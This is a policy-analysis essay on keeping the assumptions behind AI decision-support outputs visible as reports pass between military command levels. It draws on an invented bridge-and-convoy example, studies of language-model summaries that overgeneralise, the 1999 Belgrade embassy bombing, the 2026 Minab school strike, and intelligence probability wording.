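# Making the assumptions behind AI recommendations auditable across military command levels

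## What an AI recommendation takes for granted, and how it travels between command levels

A decision support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who decides. Civilians use such systems daily when a navigation app proposes a route or a ride-hailing app chooses the car, a job once done by a human dispatcher. Armed forces use them to plan routes, distribute supplies, simulate how an opponent may respond, and estimate how a strike would affect nearby civilians. Many of the newer systems rely on artificial intelligence (AI), especially machine learning, in which a computer derives its own rules from many examples.

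Every output of such a system depends on assumptions, which are things that the system or a person takes as true without establishing them, such as that a map is up to date or that a road is open. The person who runs the system may know these assumptions well, but in an army the output seldom stays with that person. It goes into a report or a plan, the plan goes to a higher headquarters, and the people or software there build on it. The problem of auditability across command levels is whether they can still find out which assumptions the output depends on, and whether an investigator could do so a year later.

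The Pentagon is moving from trial adoption of AI decision support tools to wider operational use, most recently in Iran, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. One of these tools, Palantir's Maven Smart System, reportedly includes Anthropic's general-purpose AI model Claude. Speed is a large part of the appeal. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) repeat public accounts that turning satellite imagery into strike recommendations once took 12 hours and takes less than a minute with Maven.

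### Reports up, orders down

An army arranges its units in layers, called command levels or echelons. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, several battalions form a brigade, and several brigades form a division. Each of these units has a commander and a staff, the officers who collect information and propose plans, called courses of action, to the commander.

Reports travel up through these levels, and orders and priorities travel down. Matei and Reed describe the two streams as unequal by design, with field units sending up abundant detail and higher headquarters sending back short directives stating the commander's intent. In the US Army's planning procedure, a staff begins when it receives a mission from the headquarters above. It analyses the mission, develops and compares courses of action, and issues orders that contain only the essential tasks. The staff below then begins with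 those orders. Every level therefore draws much of its material from work that another level has already completed.

Matei and Reed want AI to do more of the condensing. In their example a battalion commander does not read forty separate updates about collapsed bridges but gets one message: the main supply route is compromised, and the system recommends an alternate route within four hours. They have a real argument for this. Research on information overload, which they cite, finds that decisions improve with more information only up to a point and then get worse. Yet the commander cannot tell from that one message how many of the forty updates were separate observations, how old they were, or whether anyone has looked at the alternate route. The article proposes four ways to measure whether such condensing works: the volume of incoming data, the time it takes to process, the speed of the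 whole decision cycle, and the users' trust. None of the four would register what the condensing left out. (In one system that the authors hold up as a model, commanders and staff do review the evidence behind each alert, so the loss is not inevitable.)

Until recently, only higher headquarters had the more complex tools, because they had large teams of analysts to run them. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Arthur Holland Michel expects similar tools to reach much lower levels, down to soldiers with tablets and computerised weapon scopes. One system's output can then become another system's input, with several headquarters in between. He writes that if a mapping system puts a civilian building in the wrong place, every later analysis and plan for that area may inherit the mistake, including those made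 by people who never opened the map.

### An invented example: the bridge, the convoy and the water

Later sections return to this invented example. A flood has cut off a town. A battalion near the river uses an image model to assess structures from aerial pictures, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the bridge will bear a convoy of relief trucks. This figure depends on the assumption that the images were taken after the last flood (assumption A1). The battalion reports this to its brigade. A planner there calculates that if the bridge holds, the convoy has a 0.8 probability of arriving on time, assuming the road beyond the bridge is open (A2). The brigade sends its plan to the division, where a second AI system recommends committing the division's only water reserve to the convoy. That recommendation assumes that another depot can cover everyone else's needs for twelve hours (A3).

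Meanwhile a partner unit also reports that the bridge is sound. It reached this view from the same images.

The division commander now has a recommendation about water that need not mention the images or a flood. If the images are a week old and the river rose two days ago, the reserve may set out for a bridge that can no longer carry it, even though everyone at every level acted reasonably. The partner unit's report makes this worse because it looks like confirmation. If the images are out of date, both reports are wrong for the same reason, so treating them as independent evidence is double counting.

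### Uncertainties, assumptions and biases

Holland Michel argues in the ICRC report that a person can use an output responsibly only if they assess its uncertainties, assumptions and biases in the context of the decision. These terms overlap in ordinary speech, but he distinguishes between them.

Uncertainty is whatever is not known about whether an output is right, including what no one can quantify. Its many sources include sensors that miss hidden objects, opponents who broadcast false signals, analysts who enter the wrong priority for a target, and screens that display correct results in a confusing way. Early in the Iraq War, US forces often located targets with satellite coordinates that were accurate only to within 100 metres. Predictions add further uncertainty. They often come with a confidence score, which reflects how closely the present case matches earlier patterns. Holland Michel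 calls this an imperfect guide to whether the prediction will hold this time.

Assumptions turn measurements into meaning. A computer can count the calls between two telephones exactly, but it is an assumption that each phone has only one user, and another that the calls reveal an organisational tie between two people. Holland Michel gives his clearest example in *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, a short Just Security article he published alongside the report. Suppose a warning system puts a red cursor on any object that is heading towards you at more than 300 knots (about 555 kilometres an hour), to mark it as a potential incoming threat. The speed and heading are measurements, and the rule adds the label "threat". The rule may work well in airspace that only military aircraft use. But airliners often fly faster than 300 knots, sometimes towards a military base, so in mixed airspace the operator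 has to remember the rule whenever a red cursor appears.

Holland Michel defines bias as a systematic difference between the world for which developers built or trained a system and the world in which people use it. If an army moves the 300-knot system from a purely military range to a busy air corridor, its errors will consistently be against airliners. In the Just Security article, he tells readers not to believe anyone who claims to have "debiased" a system, since every system is biased against something or someone in some setting. This is almost true by definition, because no training set matches every place where an army might go. The useful question is then whether a known bias matters in the setting at hand, and he concludes that people should keep the system to settings where the bias is less likely to arise.

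In the bridge example, the bridge may still fail even if the images are recent, and the 0.9 is meant to express that uncertainty. A1 is an assumption, and the 0.9 depends on it without measuring how likely it is to be true. There would be a bias if, say, the developers had trained the image model on concrete motorway bridges and the battalion used it on an old masonry one. These categories overlap, since an assumption can produce a bias, and an assumption the user does not know about adds uncertainty. Separating them is still useful to someone who has to check an output, because uncertainty calls for a better measurement, an assumption for a phone call to ask when the aircraft flew, and a bias for a look at the training data.

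### Who put the assumption there

Programmers write some assumptions into the code, such as the 300-knot rule or a route planner's rule that shorter roads are better. The person who chose such a rule can explain why, and an auditor with access to the code can read it. Systems of this kind are also deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output and the auditor can run the case again.

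Machine learning can produce the same behaviour without anyone programming in a 300-knot threshold. Developers give the system many examples that people have labelled, and if enough of those labelled "incoming threat" are fast objects on a particular heading, the system will probably label similar objects the same way later. The operator sees the same red mark as before, but no line of code contains the threshold, and nothing in the mark shows if the training set contained hardly any airliners. The ICRC report cites a similar real case. SKYNET, an American system that analysed location and phone use, gave a well-known journalist a high probability of belonging to al-Qaeda, higher than it gave many actual members. People who report on armed groups have travel and phone patterns similar to those of the groups' members.

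Holland Michel calls each of the millions of parameters in a learned model an "assumption" about what the observed characteristics mean. This is a fair description of the difficulty, but it gives an auditor little to work with, because a single parameter seldom means anything that an officer could dispute. People can pass on and argue about assumptions that fit into a sentence, such as "the images were taken after the flood". For a learned system, somebody has to work out those sentences after the fact and may get them wrong.

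Users also add assumptions, first when they supply data and settings and later when they interpret the output. A planner who tells the software to put speed above everything else assumes that nothing else matters as much, which would be a poor assumption with civilians on the road. If a tool reports only that one vehicle is moving faster than the others around it, the operator decides whether its speed makes it a threat. These assumptions are often the easiest to state, but also the easiest to lose, because they may exist only in someone's head. A2 in the bridge example could well be one of them, if the planner took the road to be open and saw no reason to write that down. A3 might be a figure that programmers built in or a setting that a logistics officer typed last month, and the division's recommendation would look the same either way.

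### Several tasks, one output

In the example of the speeding vehicle, if the tool reports only speed, a person knowingly infers the danger, and a colleague can object. If the system performs both steps, it reports only a threat. The result still depends on the assumption that speed indicates danger, but that assumption is now inside the software, with no intermediate result for anyone to question. Merging tasks therefore moves assumptions that people used to make into the system and makes them harder to see.

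The ICRC report describes how a single system could detect a target, estimate its role among the opponent's forces, simulate the outcomes of several courses of action and select the best plan. A person would then receive one recommendation to approve or reject. Even a single label can depend on several conditions that the operator doesn't see. For example, a system may be more likely to mark a vehicle as hostile if it departs from "normal" driving, comes from a certain district and appears soon after a nearby enemy attack, but the operator sees only the label. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly note that such systems have already shaped the decision by the time a person becomes involved.

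It is harder to say how common full mergers are. Holland Michel worked from interviews and published literature, and nobody in that material has counted the assumptions in systems now in service. One expert he interviewed remarked that military personnel still have specific jobs, many of which involve only one kind of decision support. A merged system can still show some of the information behind its recommendations. In a hypothetical case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, one system gives analysts a ranked list of targets with a confidence level, sources and a damage estimate for each, and when the options narrow it reports that the remaining munition has a larger blast radius. Even so, the list would not show the analysts which signs the system uses to identify a target.

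In the bridge example, each of the three levels makes its own statement, and a careful officer at division can still call the brigade and ask about the road. If one system replaces the chain, taking in the images and returning a recommendation on the water reserve, A1, A2 and A3 are all implicit in a single sentence.

### Passing on, quantifying, explaining, and what an audit adds

An assumption is passed on when it reaches the next level together with the output, but it is hard to know which assumptions to send. Holland Michel stresses in the ICRC report that an uncertainty or assumption matters only where it could change the outcome: a few metres of doubt about a target's position may matter little in empty country but a great deal in a city. The level that produces an output often does not know what the next level will use it for. The date of the images hardly matters to a battalion that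 wants to send a foot patrol across the bridge, but it may matter more than anything else in the file to a division about to stake its only water reserve. If the battalion sends every assumption, the division will have too much to read, but if it sends only some, it has to choose them without knowing what the division is deciding. Usually the conclusion is passed on without the evidence and doubts behind it, which organisation theorists call uncertainty absorption.

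Quantifying means saying how likely the output is to be right and how much depends on each assumption. This is easier for some predictions than for others. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. For example, physics determines whether a beam will carry a given load, but whether the road beyond is open may depend on what other people do. Quantifying is also difficult because no single measure fits all kinds of uncertainty, and the ICRC report finds no generally accepted standard for conveying even one kind to the person who has to deal with it.

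Explaining an output means giving the next command level the reasons for it in a form they can question. If the output comes from a written rule, quoting the rule may be enough. For a learned model, someone has to build a separate tool to explain the output, and according to the same report, it has been hard to make these tools' explanations understandable without oversimplifying.

An audit is an examination, during or after a decision, of what an output rested on and who accepted it. Passing on, quantifying and explaining help the commander who must decide tonight. The auditor was probably not in the room and may have reason to doubt the participants' memories, so an audit needs something more: a record from the time of the decision that ties each output to the people who relied on it. (The ICRC report itself also speaks of audits of systems before deployment, and warns that these may fail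 to foresee which flaws will matter in a particular place.)

An airstrike on Al Hawijah, Iraq, in June 2015 shows what such an examination looks for. The target was a vehicle-bomb factory in a densely populated area, and the strike killed 70 civilians. The model that estimated collateral damage made no allowance for secondary explosions, and its estimate was low. During the investigation, a military official observed that anyone who knew the target was a bomb factory had no good reason to take that estimate as accurate. The finding depends on both the assumption in the model and what the people who accepted its estimate knew. A search for a malfunction would have missed it. Holland Michel argues in the Just Security article that, short of hacking or a technical fault, a computer does what its algorithms and code lead it to do, and that the error lies with the people who act on the result.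 That may be too generous to the developers, but it is useful to an auditor because a rule can work as designed and still produce a wrong result, as the 300-knot rule does when it marks an airliner.

Authors disagree about which method would serve these purposes best. Some want every recommendation to carry a probability, which the next command level can combine with its own. Others favor provenance records, which store what data, processes and people produced an output, so that anyone can trace two reports back to the same set of images. Others would have staffs list the assumptions and the conclusions that depend on each one. Others want the AI system to explain its output in words that a staff officer can question. Some expect little from explanation and would rather test systems thoroughly and limit where people may use them.

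Many authors hold more than one of these views. In one short memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for readable traces of the system's reasoning, logs, and more testing. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a system may run, and that units document its flaws and their own mistakes with it, much as the services already report mishaps.

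## How assumptions are lost on the way up and on the way down

In the bridge example, the date of the aerial images was lost without anyone hiding it. The battalion reported only its conclusion, and the brigade planned with that conclusion. When the division considered its water reserve, the date was still at the battalion, two headquarters below. March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, called this uncertainty absorption, which means passing on the inferences drawn from evidence instead of the evidence. The people who receive an inference have nothing to check it against, so they can only trust the sender or go back and ask. Whoever is closest to the evidence therefore has a good deal of influence, because everyone further along treats that person's judgement as a fact.

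### Why summarising for a superior removes the doubts

A superior asks for a summary in order to read less. If four battalions each sent the brigade commander every image, calculation and reservation behind their reports, the commander would have to repeat the work of four staffs, so leaving things out is the purpose of a summary. Doubts are easy to leave out because they make the plan harder to write. For example, a battalion may report that a bridge will hold, which the brigade can use in its plan, and omit that the pictures of the bridge may have been taken before the flood.

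The sender's position also makes doubts more likely to be left out. The battalion had to decide whether the bridge was sound before it could do anything else, and after that it had no further use for the doubt. An officer may also worry that a report full of reservations will look unfinished. Higher headquarters often asks for information in a way that leaves no space to record doubts. If a brigade asks for the status of every crossing in a table with one status column, it will get one word per bridge.

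The loss compounds with each level. Suppose, for illustration, that each headquarters keeps the date of the images with a probability of 0.8. The date then survives two handovers with a probability of 0.64 and three with about 0.51, and once it is lost, no later level can restore it without going back to the source. This calculation treats the handovers as independent, which they probably are not. If all the levels use the same report form, the date may well survive all three handovers when the form has a space for it, but will always disappear at the first when it does not.

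Armies need uncertainty absorption, because without it a division commander would receive forty bridge reports and no plan. It becomes a problem when a later level needs to know about a doubt that an earlier level removed. Probabilities, provenance records, lists of assumptions and explanations are meant to help the later level recover that doubt, while testing AI systems and limiting their use should make recovery necessary less often.

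### Assumptions that come down as settings

Higher headquarters also send assumptions downwards, and with software these may arrive as numbers in a settings file. Imagine that the division wants relief convoys to move quickly, so it gives its brigades a route planner with a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety. The planner rates each route from 0 to 1 on both and adds up the weighted ratings:

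score = 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × safety

The northern route is rated 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for safety, and the southern route 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety, the northern route scores 0.78 and the southern 0.69, so the planner recommends the northern route. With equal weights, the scores would be 0.70 and 0.75, and it would recommend the southern one. The recommendation changes when the weight on speed falls below about 0.57, but the brigade sees only "northern route recommended". An officer there might know that families are walking along the northern road, but not that the ranking depends on a preference someone at division entered for a different operation.

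There is a good case for letting the division choose the weight, because how much risk to accept is a commander's decision and it would be odd for every battalion to make its own. But a setting that was sensible when it was chosen can later stop fitting, and the people at the bottom who can see the problem don't know about the setting chosen at the top.

A threshold set by a higher command can come back to it looking like an observation. Suppose a division decides that its software should display a bridge as "passable" if the probability that it will hold is at least 0.85. The battalion's image model gives 0.9, so the screen shows "passable" and the battalion reports the bridge as passable. A planner at division will read this as something the battalion observed, although it also depends on the division's own rule. The report would have been the same at 0.86, but at 0.84 the plan would have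 left the bridge out. Unless the report includes the threshold and the date on which someone chose it, neither level can easily tell the division's setting from the battalion's finding.

### What people drop when they pass information along

In *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier tested a process similar to reporting up a chain of command. They gave the first person in each chain of ten information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person told the second, who told the third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate along the chain, and different chains ended up with different messages. The participants' sense of how dangerous triclosan was got passed on better than the facts did, because people reshaped the message to fit what they already thought. If a staff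 behaves similarly, a division would receive the battalion's confidence largely unchanged but without the reasons for it.

Two of the same researchers later studied how stress affects a single handover. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, had 146 people read articles about triclosan and then inform another person about it. Participants who had been put under stress beforehand became less concerned by the reading than the others did. This suggests that stress in a wartime headquarters could make people less alert to a warning rather than more. But the study concerned a chemical in household products and a stress that participants knew would soon be over.

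Reassurance also seems to spread more easily than warning. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* reports an experiment in which people in a network could send their neighbours a "safe" or a "danger" signal while a disaster might or might not be coming. Safe signals spread significantly faster, and whether a signal was true made no detectable difference to its speed. False reassurances therefore spread faster than true warnings, even though an informant in the network could have circulated an accurate alert. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes a similar experiment with several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals reached more people than true warnings in the first round, but fewer in later rounds. People can evidently learn to pass on bad news, but the participants learned by finding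 out soon afterwards whether the disaster had happened, while a battalion may never hear what became of a plan that used its report.

The participants in these studies were not military staff. Staff officers train together, share a vocabulary and fixed report formats, and can phone a battalion to ask what it meant, which the tenth person in an experimental chain cannot do. But they also have far more to read, and a junior officer may hesitate to trouble a general for reasons that laboratory volunteers don't have. The experiments make it plausible that conditions and warnings get lost even when everyone means well, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how often this happens between a brigade and a division.

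### What language models drop

If a headquarters uses a language model to condense its reports, assumptions can be lost at that step too. The best measurements of what such a model leaves out come from medicine and science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three ways a summary can claim more than its source, all of which have counterparts in a staff report.

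The most common change was to turn a statement about a specific group into one about a whole category. For example, the battalion writes that three of the four crossings it checked can carry trucks, and the model shortens this to "the crossings can carry trucks". Models also changed the past tense to the present. When "the bridge was intact when the aircraft passed" becomes "the bridge is intact", the reader can no longer see assumption A1, that the images are recent enough. Finally, they turned descriptions into advice, so a calculation of when the convoy would arrive became a recommendation to send it.

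One of their real examples concerns a diabetes drug. The original paper reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none, and that it had no effect on body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. That may be true, but it omits the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, all of which a doctor treating a patient would want.

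Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad claim, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries. When the researchers instructed the model not to introduce any inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Across the models, this instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and went from 31 down to 24. With the plain instruction, ChatGPT-4o added a broad claim in 48 cases and removed one in only 3, so these errors do not cancel out.

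The models differed a great deal. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the originals, and they recommend Claude for this kind of work. That is slightly too favourable to the newest version they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made broad claims in 40 summaries, compared with 20 of the originals, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Temperature controls how random a model's wording is, and setting it to zero rather than 0.7 cut the odds of a broad claim by 76 per cent. This is an easy precaution for anyone who controls the setting, but users of an ordinary chat window generally don't.

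The paper's comparison with human writers is probably the most relevant part for a staff. Medical experts had also summarized the 100 full articles for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Their summaries did not contain significantly more broad claims than the articles, while the odds of a broad claim were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Trained people who know what their readers will do with a summary can evidently keep the conditions in, and a headquarters that replaces them with a model may lose a safeguard it did not know it had. According to the paper, press officers, who have reasons to make research sound exciting, might have done worse than the experts.

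Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether claims went beyond the source, not whether the broader claims were justified. They tested their newest models in March 2025, and developers have since released several generations of better ones, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to systems in use today. Current models may still have the problem, though, because most of the newer models in this study overgeneralised more than the older ones.

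All of these summaries were also made in a single step. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) built chains of language models in which each model received a text, produced a new one from it and passed the new text on. The texts drifted towards particular values of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and drifted more when the instructions were loose. But those four measures would not detect the loss of a date or a condition, which a division would need to measure before it let one model summarise another's summary.

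### Belgrade, 1999: a location that nobody questioned

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The planners had meant to hit a building about 300 metres away, the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP), which supported the Yugoslav military. The headquarters was the only target the CIA picked in the eleven-week campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). No AI was involved, so the case shows how much an organisation can lose between levels even without it.

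George Tenet, then director of the CIA, described the errors to a House committee that July in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The CIA had the directorate's street address, but an air force needs coordinates. An intelligence officer took three maps, none of which showed the building, and arrived at the embassy's position instead by using "intersection" and "resection", which soldiers learn to locate distant objects when navigating on land. These methods give an approximate position and are unsuitable for aiming a bomb.

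Several groups of people then reviewed the target, and each relied on something that an earlier step had left unexamined.

| Review | What the reviewers relied on | What they did not have |
|---|---|---|
| Three meetings at the CIA | The officer's location for the building | Any discussion of how the officer had found it |
| US European Command and the Joint Staff | A target package with no cautionary language | The method, and how far to trust it |
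| Check of the coordinates | A database entry that an analyst had made for the same target | An independent source |
| Assessment of possible harm to civilians | Databases of embassies, hospitals and similar sites | The embassy's address since its move in 1996 |

Tenet told the committee that the first mistake "took on the mantle of fact", which is a good description of uncertainty absorption. He called the coordinate check circular. It compared the target sheet with information that an analyst had put into the database, so agreement between the two proved very little. This is the same double counting as when the partner unit reports the bridge sound from the same images.

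Although the reviewers had the wrong building, they did some of their work carefully. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told the same hearing that planners had noticed an athletic facility near the target and chose to attack at midnight so that the facility would be empty.

Part of the failure came from decisions made higher up, years earlier. Tenet explained that the agencies built their databases to catalogue targets and gave little attention to other places, including embassies. Managers had given database upkeep a low priority and often cut it first when resources were short. That choice may have been defensible at the time, but it meant that an empty search result was weak evidence that no embassy stood nearby. The people who ran the search in 1999 took it to mean that there was none.

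Hamre thought a recorded assumption would have prevented the strike, because the planners would have gone back for a better location. The target folder did not include the method the officer had used to locate the building, and he told the committee that if it had, "we would not have executed the target with that target folder". He was speaking with hindsight, and for a department with an interest in showing that a simple fix would be enough. But he had read thousands of pages and interviewed dozens of people, and his claim is specific enough to be believable. One line would have been enough, such as "position estimated from a 1997 map by resection, approximate, not confirmed". He proposed that folders for buildings that are hard to tell apart should record how the analysts found the location and how confident they are. He saw no need for this with oil refineries or railway yards, which are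 easy to recognize.

The planners needed a warning that the database as a whole did not reliably track embassy moves. A date on the embassy's own entry would probably have helped less, because they would never have seen it. They searched for sensitive sites close to their coordinates, and the databases still placed the embassy at its old address, some four miles away.

American officials had visited the embassy at its new address, and a 1997 intelligence report gave that address correctly, but nobody had entered it in the database. A CIA officer with no part in the targeting heard about the FDSP nomination by chance and remembered that the FDSP's headquarters was a block away from the chosen spot. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. By that evening he had information that tended to confirm his doubt, but he did not manage to pass it on before leaving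 for a training course. When he called again on 7 May, the aircraft was on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters, but the people in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that it was still a legitimate target belonging to the same directorate. Recollections differ about who said what. A dated note in the target folder would have reached everyone who opened it in those three days, and the committee would not have had to reconstruct two telephone calls from people's memories.

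### Minab, 2026: an old record in a new system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. The case has become the standard example of what may go wrong when a military relies on AI, so it matters which parts of it are established.

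Responsibility for the strike is fairly clear. Within days, American military investigators tentatively concluded that US forces were likely responsible, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, then appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Appearing before the House of Representatives in May, the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, linked the impact to an American attack. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to consider it a war crime. It concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military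 target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

How the school came to be on a target list is much less certain. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), written by Bloomberg reporters and published in the Los Angeles Times. It depends heavily on unnamed officials who were directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials may well be right, but outsiders can't check their claims against the inquiry's report.

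According to the reporters, American intelligence had identified the site years earlier as a Revolutionary Guard compound and never corrected the entry. They found support for this in commercial satellite images, which show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main database from which the military draws its targets. Before the war, staff fed the uncorrected entry and many others into Palantir's Maven system, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

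The same officials said the administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, which left less time to finalise each target. The attacks hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. With Maven, work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. These reviews were not required, and the officials could not say whether one would have led to a warning.

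Some CENTCOM staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Staff may have assumed that the software checked the age of the data, while the company assumed that this was the government's job. If so, each target went forward without anyone having checked how old its data was. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, would have made this worse.

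No public evidence shows that an AI system caused the strike, or that a model misidentified the school or picked it out. The officials blamed excessive reliance on AI, which is a criticism of the people who used it. The faulty entry was older than the war plan. Even the word "recommended" is ambiguous, because the published account doesn't make clear whether the software ranked the site highly or staff chose it with the software's help. A log from Maven could settle this, but none has been published.

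The inquiry has moved slowly. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed the same report in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) and said the Pentagon had failed for months to start a final phase. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the investigation had been all but complete for several months, though the two accounts may concern different reviews. In October, Bloomberg's sources said Pentagon officials were planning to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was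 still going on. By 27 November, after the elections, it had still not released its conclusions, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Washington had not formally accepted responsibility either.

If the press account is right, a dated assumption could have helped here more than in Belgrade, because the outdated entry was the target's own. A note reading "Military compound, use last confirmed", followed by a year, would have stayed with the target's entry wherever it was passed on. Nobody would have had to read a thousand such notes, because software can quickly set aside every site that no one has confirmed for five years. On the eve of the war the resulting list might have been awkwardly long, and commanders in a hurry might have approved the sites on it without checking them, but there would then be a record that they had done so.

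The doubt in the analyst's 2019 remarks was on file for years, but in a place where the people choosing targets had no reason to look. Besides being written down, it needed a link to the entry it contradicted, which is what advocates of provenance records want.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies.

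## The case for attaching probabilities to each recommendation

If a battalion reports that a bridge is "probably sound", its brigade can't calculate how likely the relief convoy is to arrive, or tell whether this bridge is a safer choice than one upstream that another battalion called "likely to hold". If the bridge collapses, nobody can show that the battalion was wrong, because "probably" left room for a collapse. If the battalion instead reports a probability of 0.9, the brigade can multiply it by the chances of the later steps and rank the bridge against others. After a hundred such reports, it can count how many of the bridges held.

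A probability such as 0.9 also fits into a status table, which a written doubt seldom does, and software at the next level can use it without interpreting anyone's prose. In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, Preece and Cerutti (2019) consider coalitions in which several countries pool their sensors and AI systems. They propose that neural networks share results in a form that includes the uncertainty, so that a partner's software can reason with it. Zeckhauser and Friedman (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, argue more generally that the aim of an intelligence estimate should be to assess uncertainty.

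### What readers take "likely" to mean

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office that wrote it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the same question of the colleagues who had agreed on the wording. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, so they had approved the phrase without agreeing on what it meant.

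Military readers also disagree about what probability phrases mean. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes a test in which 23 NATO officers read sentences that differed only in the phrase used to express probability, and assigned a percentage to each. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other phrases.

Many organisations have responded with official dictionaries of probability words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that these dictionaries vary greatly and that only a few have been tested empirically. They propose setting the ranges from evidence about how people understand the words. A dictionary also helps only if the reader has it in mind. When Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the climate panel's terms in 24 countries,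 readers took the strong phrases to be milder than the panel intended, but came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase. Adding the range is easy, though the word then tells the reader little more.

### Likelihood and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets a common rule for such words. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), ties seven phrases to percentages: almost no chance (1 to 5), very unlikely (5 to 20), unlikely (20 to 45), roughly even chance (45 to 55), likely (55 to 80), very likely (80 to 95) and almost certain (95 to 99).

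The directive separates the likelihood of an event, such as the bridge holding, from confidence in the judgement, which depends on its basis, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not state both in the same sentence. They might write that the bridge will very likely hold, and then, in a new sentence, that they have low confidence in this because nobody has confirmed the date of the images.

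ODNI also requires analysts to state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and to explain what follows if it is wrong. A1, the assumption that the aircraft took the images after the last flood, meets both conditions. An analyst who followed the directive would therefore have sent A1 up the chain of command with the 0.9. Belgrade and Minab both involved target data, which differs from a written assessment, and an AI system's output on a battalion's screen differs from both.

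Separating likelihood from confidence has worked less well than intended. A 2019 paper released by the National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) reports that the original 2007 directive never defined confidence levels. Agencies agreed on "high", "moderate" and "low" but not on the criteria, analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and senior readers were confused. The 2015 revision did not end the confusion. Part of the trouble is that the two measures are not independent, since an analyst who strongly doubts the evidence should not be almost certain of the conclusion. NIU gives the invented example of an invasion that analysts judge "almost certain" with "low confidence", and calls it nonsensical.

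Some practitioners find even the seven phrases too fine. A former insider's opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls the scale cumbersome, reports that analysts seldom use it, and describes debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the reader needed only to know that it was likely. That may be enough for one judgement read by one person, but it is a poor rule for a chain of judgements. Suppose a plan needs three steps in a row, each "very likely" given the ones before. The chance that all three succeed lies between 0.8³, which is 0.51, and 0.95³, which is 0.86. In the directive's terms, that ranges from a roughly even chance to very likely, and the third headquarters cannot tell where in that range the plan falls.

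### Grading the source and the report

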